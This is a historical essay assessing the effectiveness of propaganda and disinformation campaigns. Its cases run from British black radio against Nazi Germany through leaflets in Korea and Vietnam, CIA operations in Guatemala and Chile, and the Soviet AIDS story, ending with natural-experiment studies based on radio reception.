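Prisoners again provided most of the evidence about the audience. In 1943 a British officer who had interviewed 200 Germans in Africa reported that Atlantiksender had a "surprisingly large audience" in the German army and already had considerable influence. Studdert quotes this conclusion with the number interviewed but no percentage, so it is only an impression. Other prisoners often praised the music. An informant in Stockholm reported in June 1942 that GS1 was the most popular station in Germany, which is hard to believe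 because most German sets could not receive it.

PWE did not expect to fool many people. Its rules required a black station to deceive listeners about who ran it and where, while a grey one had only to persuade them that the British did not control it. PWE filed Atlantiksender and Soldatensender Calais as grey, though most practitioners would have called them black. The disguise also served as an excuse for listeners, since Germany punished people for listening to foreign radio, in the worst cases with death. Several prisoners admired this and explained that if an officer walked in during the news, they could say they had taken it for an ordinary German station.

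This makes the evidence of deception hard to interpret, because a man who was deceived and a man who wanted an excuse for listening would have said the same thing. Some listeners do seem to have been deceived. PWE was surprised that one batch of U-boat prisoners thought the U-boat commander in Paris had approved Atlantiksender. Rowen heard from a former pupil whose Greek teacher had taken Soldatensender Calais for straight news.

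In late 1943, a German lieutenant, Heinz Mende, wrote to the propaganda ministry of his own accord to ask whether a radio station he had heard was German. He had tuned in by chance at home in Saxony on 23 November, while the British were bombing Berlin. The jazz frightened his wife, who thought he had found a foreign station. The announcer then described in detail what the previous night's raid had hit, which German news never did. Mende detected "the poison of enemy propaganda" in almost every item, but he was still not certain. His wife, who had worked at Siemens in Berlin, remembered colleagues talking about a station they could hear clearly during raids.

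Goebbels noticed the same thing five days later, writing in his diary that the station did "a very clever job of propaganda" and that the English evidently knew exactly what they had destroyed. People seem to have listened mainly for the news and the dance music, whether or not they saw through the disguise. One German jazz fan remembered that he and his friends regarded Delmer's stations as "a sort of war cabaret".

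### What the broadcasts led people to do

Rowen retells a story from Delmer's memoirs about the fighting around Cherbourg in 1944. Soldatensender Calais had been hinting at an American phosphorus shell that could penetrate anything. A German general who had orders to hold his fort to the last man offered to give up if the Americans fired one, because that would prove his position was hopeless. They fired an ordinary anti-tank shell at the wall, and he came out with his men. If the story is true, the rumour was useful, but the general was already negotiating and wanted a respectable reason to stop. Delmer is also an unreliable source on his own successes. Smithsonian magazine describes his accounts as "a confusing mix of fact and fiction".

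Better evidence comes from the last weeks of the war, when PWE used Aspidistra to impersonate German stations. When a German station went silent ahead of a raid, the British transmitter took over its frequency and kept broadcasting in its name. On 24 March 1945 listeners heard a false order to evacuate a chosen few and leave everyone else to face death bravely. Later broadcasts warned people not to act on telephone instructions without ringing back to check them, and invited them to move to seven imaginary "bomb-free zones". When German stations broadcast warnings about these intrusions, the British announcers broadcast the same warnings. The German authorities eventually stopped giving instructions by ordinary radio and used only a wired network that reached far fewer people.

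German officials themselves documented this change in behaviour. A Nazi official in Westphalia also reported "considerable misunderstandings and great unrest" among the population. The number of people who fled because of a false broadcast is unknown, since millions of Germans had other reasons to flee. Delmer later drove past crowds of refugees and did not ask any of them why they had left. "I did not want to know," he wrote. The Allied armies were crossing the Rhine by the time of the intrusions, so the false broadcasts could at most have hastened a defeat that was already certain.

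Smithsonian magazine links the confusion to a train carrying 2,500 prisoners from Bergen-Belsen, which its guards abandoned in April 1945 after reports that enemy forces were approaching. American soldiers found the train soon afterwards, so the reports were true, and the guards would have had good reason to run even without the broadcasts from Milton Bryan.

### Rumours that came back

PWE also planted rumours, which its staff called "sibs", from the Latin for hissing. They spread them by word of mouth, through contacts in neutral countries and over the secret stations. For example, the Chief defended himself for telling London about a typhus epidemic on the Russian front. PWE had invented both the epidemic and the leak.

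PWE could not follow a rumour through Germany, so it looked for "come-backs", signs that the rumour had reappeared in places such as a newspaper, a prisoner's conversation, an intercepted message or an official denial. It prized denials most. The German news agency issued a long statement denying Atlantiksender's story that rising death rates were ruining the insurance companies. Wilhelm Schepmann, the head of the Nazi stormtroopers, had to deny that he was planning an armed force to rival the one run by the SS. In 1942 Radio Berlin denied rumours, spread by GS1 and another of Delmer's stations, that U-boat crews were badly trained. American monitors thought this unprecedented, because German propagandists normally ignored secret stations.

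A come-back shows that a story has travelled, much as breakout does for a modern online operation. It does not show that people believed the story or acted on it, and officials may deny a rumour because they are nervous rather than because it is spreading. Come-backs also cannot give a success rate, because they leave out the rumours that failed to spread. The same rumour can also start independently in more than one place, especially if it is plausible, like the one about badly trained U-boat crews.

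Some come-backs were also PWE's own material, repeated by the Allied press. Smithsonian magazine reports that American newspapers regularly quoted the stations on their front pages as reliable sources. A British analyst who saw such a report might have counted it as evidence of German gossip.

### Haw-Haw's audience

The best wartime audience figures for enemy radio come from Britain, where the BBC could ask people what they listened to. Germany broadcast openly in English from Hamburg, and a Daily Express critic nicknamed its announcers "Lord Haw-Haw". The name later came to refer to William Joyce, a British fascist who had gone to Germany just before the war. Newspapers publicized the broadcasts by urging readers to tune in for a laugh.

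Doherty's *German Wireless Propaganda in English* describes Robert Silvey's research for the BBC in the winter of 1939–40, which drew on 34,000 interviews, 750 written questionnaires and a separate survey of 5,000 adults. At the end of January 1940, one adult in six listened to Hamburg regularly, three in six listened occasionally and two never did, which would mean about six million regular listeners and 18 million occasional ones. By the end of February, regular listening had fallen by a third. Questionnaire respondents could tick several reasons why others listened. The most common were that Haw-Haw's news was so fantastic that it was funny (58 per cent), that everyone else was talking about it (50 per cent) and that his voice and manner were amusing (38 per cent). Only 26 per cent thought that people hoped to get more news.

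Silvey also asked who would gain from the war, because Hamburg constantly told its listeners that ordinary Britons would not gain. Respondents could name more than one group.

| Who would gain from the war | Regular Hamburg listeners | People who never listened |
|---|---|---|
| America | 57% | 45% |
| Big business | 39% | 30% |
| The Jews | 21% | 17% |
| Britain and France | 13% | 12% |
| No opinion | 9% | 16% |

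Regular listeners differed from other people by 12 percentage points in their opinion on America, but they were also more interested in politics and more likely to have an opinion about anything. Among only those with an opinion, the gap shrinks to nine points. The remaining gap could reflect Haw-Haw's influence or the kind of person who chose to listen, and it is impossible to tell which from one survey. Silvey favoured the second explanation. Regular listeners were more favourable than others to food rationing, which was not the effect Hamburg wanted, and he found little evidence that they would have thought differently if Hamburg had never broadcast in English.

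When asked whether Hamburg had ever made a really good point, 14.5 per cent of listeners mentioned poverty and unemployment in Britain. Only 0.8 per cent mentioned Jewish influence, one of Joyce's favourite subjects. British newspapers also made the points that listeners found convincing.

Even these figures may be too high. Doherty points out that Haw-Haw was fashionable, and that claiming to have heard him was a way of joining in. Vladimir Rubinstein, who had monitored foreign radio for the BBC, suspected the corporation inflated the figures to get more money. After the bombing started, though, people had a reason to hide that they listened. Doherty concludes that the early audience was smaller than historians usually suppose, but that many of those who did listen took the broadcasts more seriously. Studdert also thinks historians have dismissed Haw-Haw too easily. He cites a housewife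 in Gateshead who wrote in her wartime diary that Haw-Haw was good for socialism and that her husband repeated his points at work. She ignored his attacks on Leslie Hore-Belisha, the Jewish war minister, because Hore-Belisha got things done.

Doherty found that Haw-Haw had little effect on British morale but a clear one on the BBC. His most measurable effect was probably to improve its radio service. Generals and officials wrote in alarm, and Sir Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft defences, thought the Hamburg broadcasts were meant to start a social revolution. The BBC moved popular programmes to the slot after the nine o'clock news, when people tended to switch over, and added a weekly talk that J. B. Priestley made famous.

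Wild stories also circulated about things Haw-Haw had supposedly said. Doherty thinks they were so unlike the real broadcasts that the people who spread them can rarely have listened. If a German agent had reported these stories to Berlin as come-backs, Berlin would have credited the station with rumours that British people had made up themselves.

### Germany's black stations

A secret German office called Bureau Concordia ran black stations aimed at Britain. The New British Broadcasting Station started in February 1940, posed as the voice of disgruntled patriots and closed each programme with "God Save the King". Speakers on Workers' Challenge swore at the ruling class in language that shocked the newspapers, which told their readers about it. An MP complained that many of his constituents did not realise the New British station was German, so it deceived some people.

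In July 1940 the station warned of a coming invasion and gave listeners advice that seemed designed to make them flee their homes and empty their bank accounts. A Liverpool diarist wrote that she had never heard "such impudence", and Studdert found no evidence that anyone followed the advice. The station had poor reception and heavy-handed jokes, and it broadcast no regular entertainment until March 1941.

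Doherty doubts that anyone could prove that similar German stations were largely responsible for the fall of France, since the German army had also broken through at Sedan. The Germans nevertheless believed that the stations had worked. Rowen quotes Goebbels on a report that attributed the French collapse largely to his secret broadcasts and called their success "one hundred per cent". British officials, who had watched France fall in six weeks, were inclined to agree. Both the winning propagandists and their frightened enemy thus credited propaganda with much of the victory, as they had after 1918.

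### "Hugely successful" or a "gigantic waste"

Studdert calls the British stations "hugely successful" and thinks historians have unfairly neglected them. He cross-checked British intelligence reports against prisoners' statements and German ministry files, and makes a strong case that the stations were popular and worried the German authorities. PWE's own veterans disagreed about whether their work had mattered. Elkes (1996), in *The Political Warfare Executive*, recounts their 1973 quarrel on the letters page of The Times. Richard Crossman, who had led the German section, wrote that subversion and black propaganda were the only parts of the war in which Britain had achieved "real pre-eminence". George Martelli, the former head of the Italian section, replied that in three years he had seen no evidence of "more than minimal" results, and called PWE's headquarters "a gigantic waste of human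 effort and public money". Lord Ritchie Calder, who had been in charge of plans, said it was extremely hard to draw conclusions, but that PWE had on the whole been "more efficient than others".

Martelli was belittling his own wartime work, which gives his view some weight, though Crossman's boasting had clearly annoyed him. Calder's claim could be true even if nobody's propaganda achieved much.

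The historian Michael Balfour judged British propaganda to Germany a failure, since Germany resisted to the end, but he blamed the demand for unconditional surrender rather than the propagandists. Studdert's evidence is about the audience rather than the outcome, so both men could be right. Elkes thinks such arguments assume that the effects of propaganda can be measured, which she doubts. She also argues that historians have judged PWE by its propaganda alone and overlooked its intelligence work, including weekly reports on German opinion that gave the government a unique view of conditions inside Germany.

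Missing records make the dispute harder to settle. Rowen writes that almost all the relevant documents were destroyed at the end of the war, and that the remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. SOE planned a survey for May 1945, when it could have asked Germans what they had heard and done, but dropped the idea. Studdert has since filled some gaps from German and American archives, and the Smithsonian article draws on thousands of pages of transcripts made at the time by governments and listening posts. The transcripts are a good record of what the announcers said, but they cannot replace a survey of listeners.

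### The American files

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency and forerunner of the CIA, worked on Delmer's stations and ran black propaganda of its own. In its files, staff wrote more frankly about the quality of the broadcasts than about their results. In mid-1944 David Winton, an OSS officer, wrote in a secret memo that the greatest criticism of the Soldatensender was that its entertainment was "of very dubious quality". He thought entertainment was by far the most important part of such a programme, because it built the audience and put soldiers in the right frame of mind for the subversive material. OSS then recruited singers, including Bernelle, to record American hits with new German words. In one, a woman at home sang that she was not made of porcelain and needed a real man in spring.

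In April 1945, PWE's deputy head thanked OSS and told its director that prisoners had confirmed how effective the records were. This is weak evidence of effectiveness, because the letter was a farewell to an ally and the prisoners had confirmed only that they liked the music.

The Boston Globe's *War of words* draws on OSS files that the CIA opened in 2000 to describe an operation against Germany. An officer proposed producing a newspaper that looked like the work of a German resistance movement and having the German post office deliver it. During raids on railways, Allied aircraft fired canisters of the newspapers into mail trains. Many copies had real addresses that OSS had taken from telephone books. German crews gathered up the scattered post and sent it on. The Globe concluded that the results of such schemes were "rarely quantifiable".

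*Radio Warfare*, Soley's 1989 study of declassified documents, describes a related station, Radio 1212, which the US Army ran from Luxembourg. Its announcers posed as loyal Rhinelanders who were tired of Nazi censorship, and they built trust with accurate news from the front. They then reported that uprisings had broken out in several German cities, hoping to start a real one. No revolution followed, so the operation failed at an aim that was, unusually, specific enough to check against events.

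### What secrecy was worth

Much of the black stations' appeal did not depend on hiding who ran them. The BBC also offered accurate news, and the Gestapo estimated that the German audience for British broadcasts grew from one million at the end of 1941 to 15 million by the autumn of 1944. According to a University of Exeter account, the true audience of the BBC's German service is unknown, though prisoners confirmed that it was popular. On these figures, it is hard to argue that broadcasters needed secrecy to reach large numbers of Germans.

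Secrecy did give listeners their alibi, and it let an apparent insider abuse German leaders in language that no official broadcaster could have used. It also protected the BBC's reputation. General Eisenhower had publicly told German civilians to stay at home, but Churchill later wanted them on the roads to obstruct the German army. The open stations could not reverse their advice without losing credibility, so Delmer's staff told civilians to leave instead.

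In March 1942 a British magazine, the National Review, revealed that GS1 was British and condemned its obscenity, and the German weekly Das Reich repeated the story in April. That summer American government monitors, whom nobody had told, were still analysing GS1 as if it might be a genuine German station, and had wondered whether the Nazis were running it. They also took the exiles' revolutionary station as a hopeful sign of political divisions inside Germany. PWE could not defend itself when critics attacked it in Parliament and the press, and it had to ask British newspapers not to report anything from its stations, in case they passed its inventions on to their readers.

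After the war, Delmer worried that his broadcasts had also done harm by helping to create the myth of an anti-Nazi German army. For years his announcers had played decent, patriotic officers who despised the Nazi Party.

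## Declassified reviews from Korea, Vietnam and the Cold War

Robert McClure, who had run Eisenhower's Psychological Warfare Division, spent most of the Korean War in charge of the US Army's psychological warfare office in Washington. He again had to convince generals that leaflets worked, and again had little evidence except what prisoners said. Over the following decades, American, British and Soviet agencies used propaganda in wars, elections and coups. Enough of their files are now public to compare what they thought they had achieved with what happened.

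### Korea

UN forces dropped billions of leaflets on North Korean and Chinese troops between 1950 and 1953. Many promised good treatment to soldiers who surrendered, because communist officers were telling their men that the South Koreans murdered prisoners and that the Americans burned them alive. Others emphasized UN air power, which 82 per cent of the prisoners in one survey named as the weapon they feared most.

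*Minds Then Hearts* (Jacobson 2005), a dissertation on American psychological warfare in Korea, found official estimates that propaganda contributed to anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of surrenders. In March 1952 McClure reported that 90 per cent of the Chinese and 77 per cent of the North Koreans who had surrendered voluntarily in 1951 gave UN propaganda as part of their reason. The Army publicly credited propaganda with about a third of all prisoners, and McClure later gave that figure too. The estimates differ partly because the high figures exclude men captured against their will.

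The Operations Research Office, a Johns Hopkins University group under contract to the Army, did the most careful work. In September and October 1950 its investigators questioned 438 North Korean prisoners. Given a list of reasons for surrendering, 55 per cent of the men chose "Read UN leaflets". In open questioning only about 10 per cent of prisoners mentioned leaflets, while almost half said they disliked communism and about 35 per cent blamed low morale or conditions at the front. A prisoner who had read a leaflet could truthfully choose that item from the list even if it had not influenced his decision to surrender.

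Kilchoon Kim and E. A. Johnson put the true share at perhaps 30 per cent and conceded that it might be as low as 10. Chance would produce an error of only about four points in a random sample of that size, so most of their range came from doubt about the prisoners' answers. Of all 150,000 North Korean prisoners, 10 per cent would be 15,000 surrenders and 55 per cent more than 80,000.

Another survey, of 1,006 North Korean and Chinese prisoners from the winter of 1950–51, at least had a comparison group. About half of the men had seen leaflets, and 44 per cent of these had surrendered rather than been captured, compared with 29 per cent of those who had seen none. The 15-point difference probably overstates the leaflets' effect, since these men had the same motives as the German prisoners for picking up leaflets and for pleasing their captors. Even so, the survey is better evidence than anything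 in the Allied files from Germany.

The dates of the surrenders suggest that the fighting was the main cause. UN forces took more than 90 per cent of their prisoners in the first year of the war. They took almost 100,000 North Koreans in October 1950 alone, as the North Korean army fell apart after the American landing at Inchon, and most of the Chinese prisoners in the spring of 1951, when Chinese offensives failed. After the front stopped moving, leaflets kept falling for two more years, but very few men surrendered. Colonel Kenneth Hansen, who ran psychological warfare at the American headquarters in Tokyo, said it had become "virtually impossible to surrender".

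American field officers distrusted these numbers, and they had some good reasons. An artillery officer could see what his shells had hit, but he couldn't see the effect of a leaflet, and the people vouching for it were the ones who had written it. They also oversold their work. They first quoted the number of leaflets dropped, which measured only their own effort, and then the number of prisoners, which stopped being a useful measure once the front stopped moving. McClure protested that the real aim was to wear down morale behind the enemy's lines, but nobody could measure that. Even Captain Herbert Avedon, who believed in psychological warfare, thought some enemy units "should be shot up or bombed, not have paper dropped on them". Other officers were uninterested. One turned down an operation, saying he knew nothing about the Chinese or about psychological warfare.

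Jacobson thinks that this indifference did more damage than any fault in the leaflets, and that propaganda had limited success where commanders used firepower to create a situation that leaflets could exploit. He suspects its greatest value was that it made communist officers spend time policing their own men. They did spend time on this, but Jacobson admits that no one can say how many UN lives it saved.

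### Vietnam

In Vietnam, the Americans had a better measure of propaganda's effect, the number of people who changed sides. The South Vietnamese government started the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme in April 1963 at the urging of American and British advisers. Aircraft dropped safe-conduct passes and broadcast appeals to Viet Cong guerrillas and their civilian helpers. Defectors were offered an amnesty, food, a small allowance, a cash reward for their weapons, some job training and a six-month exemption from the government's draft. These benefits mattered as well as the leaflets. In November 1964, about 4,000 people answered a propaganda campaign in one southern province, but nobody was there to receive or feed them, and most left within a week.

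RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military, studied the Chieu Hoi programme repeatedly. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) used interviews and the personnel cards of over a thousand defectors, and found that people left for personal reasons such as hardship, fear, homesickness or anger at being criticised. Few of the men interviewed cited Viet Cong defeats, and many still expected the Viet Cong to win. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973) gives the fullest history and the official total of over 194,000 defectors in nine years. Koch had worked on the programme and said she was not attempting a critical assessment, though she recorded plenty of criticism.

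Her yearly figures follow the war and the politics in Saigon much more closely than the propaganda. Monthly defections fell from 1,700 in May 1963 to under 100 that November, when a coup overthrew President Diem. In February 1968, during the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive, only 763 people defected. In 1969, after the offensive had failed and as government troops moved into villages that the Viet Cong had held, defections reached a record 47,023. The programme's managers understood this, writing in planning papers at the time that massive numbers would come only when new areas passed suddenly into government hands, and that the rate in any area fell once the government had pacified it.

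Supporters emphasized how little each defector cost. Koch puts the cost per defector at $14 up to 1965, but for 1967 she gives $250 in one place and over $350 in another. Dividing the programme's yearly cost by the number of defectors gives higher figures for some years.

| Year | Defectors | Programme budget or cost | Cost per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 27,178 | $9.9 million | $364 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | $22.9 million | $1,260 |
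| 1969 | 47,023 | $28.5 million | $606 |
| 1970 | 32,565 | $12.9 million | $396 |

Koch gives a figure of $350 per defector for 1969. The totals behind these figures include spending on armed propaganda teams of former defectors, which took about half the money by 1970, so neither figure is the cost of one defection. All these sums were tiny compared with the cost of killing a guerrilla. By one official estimate, the military defectors of 1967 saved over 3,000 allied soldiers' lives. The estimate assumes each of them would otherwise have fought until he was killed, which is doubtful for men so eager to leave.

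It is also unclear who the 194,000 were. In the programme's early days American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. The official definition included anyone who had served the other side "voluntarily or not", and the lists included porters, draft dodgers and deserters. Some men went home, were recruited by the Viet Cong again, and could then defect a second time. The draft exemption gave young men in newly occupied villages a reason to pose as ex-guerrillas. Few senior people defected, and hardly any North Vietnamese soldiers did, only 368 in the record year.

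The defection count for 1969, the record year, is the most suspect. From November 1968 the government paid a reward, nationwide, to anyone who persuaded a Viet Cong member to defect, with larger sums for higher ranks. In the first half of 1969 officials credited these "third parties" with three-quarters of all defections. Many of them, including some government officials, had not persuaded anyone, and staff at the reception centres were offering to split the reward with men who had come in by themselves. The government ended the scheme that summer. Some of the year's defectors were later found to be refugees or forced labourers.

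Even if the reported numbers are heavily discounted, tens of thousands of real guerrillas must have left, and their loss hurt the Viet Cong. In a captured assessment from April 1971, one of their regional headquarters complained that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had defected. Headquarters have blamed enemy propaganda for their own failures before, as Ludendorff did, but this assessment was for internal use and described lost manpower, which is harder to misjudge than lost morale. Individual defectors could also matter a great deal. In April 1968 Tran Van Dac revealed the plans for the next wave of attacks, and the programme's American director thought this alone had justified the year's spending.

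Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, thought there were never enough defections to affect the enemy seriously. The strength estimates mostly support his view. About 28,000 Viet Cong fighters defected in 1969, a fifth of the force's estimated strength of 140,000, but the Viet Cong recruited about 57,000 people that year, and the estimate for 1970 was still 140,000. Koch warns that the Americans made these estimates separately and that they do not add up properly. But the war ended in 1975 when the North Vietnamese army took Saigon, and its soldiers had almost never responded to the leaflets.

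### Guatemala, 1954

The CIA set out to bring down the government of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, who had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company and relied on the country's small communist party for advice. On 1 May 1954 the CIA began broadcasting from Nicaragua as the Voice of Liberation, a station that claimed to be run by rebels hidden in the Guatemalan jungle. In mid-June Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel, crossed the border from Honduras with a few hundred men, and the station described large columns marching on the capital. Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

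CIA officers were delighted, and the station's part in the victory became a legend inside the agency. They told Eisenhower in a briefing that Castillo Armas had lost only one man, although dozens had died. A more sober account came only in the 1990s, when the agency hired the historian Nick Cullather to write an internal history from its own files, later published as *Secret History*.

Cullather's history describes a failing invasion. At Gualán about thirty soldiers held off a much larger rebel force, and at Puerto Barrios policemen and dock workers beat back another. Árbenz's government fell because the officers he sent to finish off the rebels would not fight. They believed the United States would send in the marines if Castillo Armas lost. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Guatemalan officers for *Shattered Hope* (1991), came to the same conclusion.

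They had reasons for fear besides the fake radio station. The US Navy was stopping ships off the coast, American planes were delivering arms to Guatemala's neighbours, and the American ambassador had made his hostility plain. Relatively few Guatemalans owned a radio, though the broadcasts may have added to the confusion in the capital. The station's American supervisor, David Atlee Phillips, claimed a more specific effect. He wrote that his team got a defecting air force officer drunk and broadcast the appeal he imagined making to other pilots to follow him, which frightened Árbenz into grounding his own planes. But Phillips was describing his own success, and the defection itself gave Árbenz reason to doubt his pilots.

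Seven years later Phillips ran the propaganda for the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, again with a clandestine radio station. No officers in Castro's army were prepared to abandon him, President Kennedy would not commit American troops, and the landing collapsed in three days.

### Chile, 1964 and 1970

Chile is an unusual case in this record because the CIA tried twice to defeat the same candidate. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, had lost the 1958 presidential election by less than three points. *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report for the US Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, uses CIA files and testimony to describe both efforts.

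In 1964 the CIA spent more than $2.6 million supporting the Chilean Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei, covering over half the cost of his campaign without telling him. The money paid for polling, voter registration, work among slum dwellers, peasants and women's groups, and an anti-communist scare campaign that included black propaganda. Frei won with 56 per cent of the vote. According to Church Committee testimony, the CIA considered the scare campaign its most effective work for him.

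In 1970 the CIA aimed only to spoil Allende's chances. Teams painted wall slogans that evoked communist firing squads, and posters warned that his victory would mean the end of religion and family life. Another Church Committee witness explained that the campaign did no extensive polling or grassroots organising this time. The CIA gave no money directly to any candidate, though American companies gave the conservative Jorge Alessandri about $700,000. Allende came first with 36.3 per cent, ahead of Alessandri on 34.9 and the Christian Democrat Radomiro Tomic on 27.8.

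Allende's loss in 1964 and win in 1970 seem to reflect the number of serious opponents he faced, rather than the success of money and organisation and the failure of posters. He won in 1970 with a smaller share of the vote than the 39 per cent or so with which he had lost in 1964. In 1964 the right-wing parties had panicked after a bad by-election result and backed Frei, while in 1970 the anti-Allende vote split in two.

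Frei beat Allende by about 17 points, so American help could have changed the winner only by moving almost nine voters in every hundred from Allende to Frei. That is a large shift, even for a campaign with this much money. According to the Church Committee staff, the CIA's own study concluded only that the intervention had given Frei a majority instead of a plurality. In 1970, the scare campaign may have cost Allende some votes, but it did not put Alessandri first, even though that would have required fewer than one voter in a hundred to switch from Allende to Alessandri.

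President Nixon then ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office by other means. The agency passed weapons to officers who were planning a coup, and another group of plotters killed the head of the army, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. Allende took office anyway. Over the next three years the CIA spent $8 million on his opponents, including $1,665,000 that Washington authorised for *El Mercurio*, the main opposition newspaper. An agency memorandum later claimed that the newspaper and other subsidised media had played an important part in setting the stage for the military coup of September 1973. The committee found no evidence that the United States took part directly in that coup. The agency had an interest in renewing the project when it wrote the memorandum, and by 1973 strikes, a collapsing economy and plotting officers were also making a coup more likely. *El Mercurio*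 might have closed without the money, though, and keeping a large newspaper open is one of the few effects in these files that a subsidy plainly could have.

The evidence on Chile is this good partly because Senator Frank Church insisted on publishing it. He released his committee's report in December 1975 over White House objections (National Security Archive, 2025). The committee's case histories of Congo, Indonesia, Laos and a country whose name is still secret were never published.

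### Indonesia, 1965

British files have filled a little of the gap on Indonesia. In 1965 Britain was fighting an undeclared border war in Borneo against Indonesia, whose president, Sukarno, opposed the creation of Malaysia. A British propaganda unit in Singapore produced a newsletter supposedly written by patriotic Indonesian exiles and sent it to influential people in Indonesia, including army officers.

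On the night of 30 September a group of Indonesian soldiers kidnapped and killed six generals. The army, under General Suharto, blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next few months soldiers and civilian militias killed at least half a million people. In October 2021 the journalists Paul Lashmar, Nicholas Gilby and James Oliver reported in *The Observer*, citing newly released files, that the newsletter had called for the elimination of the communists and urged the army to carry on with its work.

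Norman Reddaway, the diplomat who ran the British propaganda campaign from Singapore, later boasted that it had helped to end Sukarno's costly war within six months and for very little money. The war did end in 1966, after Suharto had taken power. According to *The Observer*, British propaganda helped to incite the massacres.

There is little doubt that it tried to, but how much it added is less clear. The best recent work on the killings puts the Indonesian army at the centre. Jess Melvin, using the army's own records from Aceh, and Geoffrey Robinson, in *The Killing Season* (2018), both describe a campaign that the army organised and that began within days of the generals' deaths. The army also controlled the press and radio, and its newspapers spread the false story that communist women had mutilated the generals' bodies. That story reached far more people than the newsletter did. The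 newsletter may have encouraged the officers who read it by showing that others approved, but they had already started the campaign.

Britain's assurance that it would not take advantage in Borneo while the generals were dealing with the communists was more useful to them than the newsletter. The United States supplied radio equipment, money for an anti-communist action group, and names of party members. If foreigners sped up the killing, this help is a more likely cause than black propaganda, though the guilt of the people who wrote the newsletter does not depend on whether it worked.

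### The AIDS story

In 1952 the Soviet Union joined China and North Korea in claiming that American aircraft were dropping infected insects on Korea, and China broadcast confessions by captured airmen. Russian documents that surfaced in 1998 showed that the claim was a fraud. American officials at the time found that the western European press mostly rejected it, but they worried about its side effects. Middle Eastern newspapers reported that American planes spraying against locusts in Iran were spreading the insects, and people in Egypt accused American health workers of breeding flies that insecticide could not kill. Jacobson concludes that the campaign reinforced existing anti-American feeling but had no significant strategic consequences.

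The AIDS story followed a similar course and spread further. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created the disease. The claim drew little attention until October 1985, when the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived it. The following year Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, made it sound scientific by arguing that the virus came from the army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries, according to the historian Thomas Boghardt's 2009 study in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

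The sponsors' own assessment is mostly missing because East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed nearly all its files in 1990. Retired officers have since called the campaign a triumph. Historians dispute how much the service directed Segal, who seems to have believed what he wrote.

In a 1992 poll, 15 per cent of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that a government laboratory had created the AIDS virus on purpose. In a survey of 500 African Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, more than a quarter thought that the virus came from a government laboratory. Some of this belief would have existed without Soviet propaganda. Rumours of a government plot were circulating in the American gay press in 1983, and black Americans had a real precedent in the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of black men with syphilis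 untreated for forty years. A survey cannot show how many people got the idea from Soviet sources and how many got it elsewhere.

The effect on policy is easier to judge and seems to have been close to zero. In the story, American soldiers stationed abroad were carrying the disease, but no government is known to have closed an American base because of it. The clearest policy change was in the Soviet Union. In 1987, when Moscow wanted American cooperation on AIDS research, Washington objected to the claim and Soviet scientists publicly disowned it. South Africa's disastrous delay in providing AIDS drugs around 2000 is sometimes linked to the story, but President Thabo Mbeki was mainly influenced by a different idea, that HIV did not cause AIDS, which he got from dissident scientists in the West.

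The worst damage may have been to people's health. Bogart and Thorburn found that black men who held conspiracy beliefs about AIDS used condoms less consistently. Their survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the behavior came first, and the KGB was not trying to change condom use.

### What came with the words

Most of these operations had more than propaganda behind them. Leaflets in Korea and Vietnam reached soldiers who were under bombardment, and those in Vietnam also promised food, money and a pardon. The Guatemalan officers feared the marines, the Indonesian army had its own reasons to destroy the communists, and Frei had a professional campaign and the support of a united right. Among the American cases, the scare posters of 1970 came closest to propaganda alone. The AIDS story relied almost entirely on words. It spread because the epidemic was frightening, but the people who believed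 it were scattered among dozens of countries and had no vote or mutiny in which to act on it.

The Ground General School's *Strategical Psychological Warfare* (1949), an Army training text, attributed the communists' defeat in the 1948 Italian election to a combination of naval movements, economic aid, the Vatican and publicity. It also advised students to exploit existing issues in a foreign country and never to create new ones.

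It is unclear from the files why propaganda changed outcomes mostly when it came with force or money. Propaganda may need force or money to have an effect, or force and money may cause nearly all of the change while propagandists get some of the credit. Force seems to explain the result in Guatemala, since the threat of invasion was enough to account for what the officers did. Propaganda seems to have mattered more in Vietnam, because a guerrilla who wanted to leave had to learn that he could do so and live. Governments also tend to add troops and money to the operations they care about most, so when a campaign used only words, its sponsor had often not tried very hard.

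## Statistical studies of radio propaganda and foreign intervention

Sponsors of propaganda rarely had a comparison group. One survey of prisoners in Korea did, but the men who picked up leaflets may already have been thinking of surrender. Since the 2000s, economists and political scientists have used differences in radio reception to make fairer comparisons. Whether a village could hear a station often depended on hills blocking the signal or on the state of the upper atmosphere, which had little to do with the villagers' politics. Researchers can therefore compare how people voted, fought or resisted in places that could hear a broadcast and in similar places that could not.

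### Reception as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, chance divides people into groups, much as a researcher might by tossing a coin. Hills divide radio audiences this way because FM signals travel roughly in straight lines. A ridge may block the signal to one village while another, just as far from the transmitter, has perfect reception.

Broadcasters put their transmitters near the people they most want to reach, so researchers can't simply compare villages with strong and weak signals. Many use a method that the economist Benjamin Olken applied to Indonesian television in 2009. They predict each village's signal by entering the position and power of every transmitter into a computer model of how terrain weakens radio waves. Then they run the model again as if the ground were flat. Among villages with the same flat-ground signal, differences in predicted signal come from hills,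 and the researchers look for matching differences in behaviour.

Medium-wave signals travel much further at night because they bounce off the ionosphere, a high layer of electrically charged air. Sunspots and the length of the day alter this layer, so a town's reception can improve or worsen from month to month even if the transmitter does not change. Researchers can then compare the same town in months of better and worse reception.

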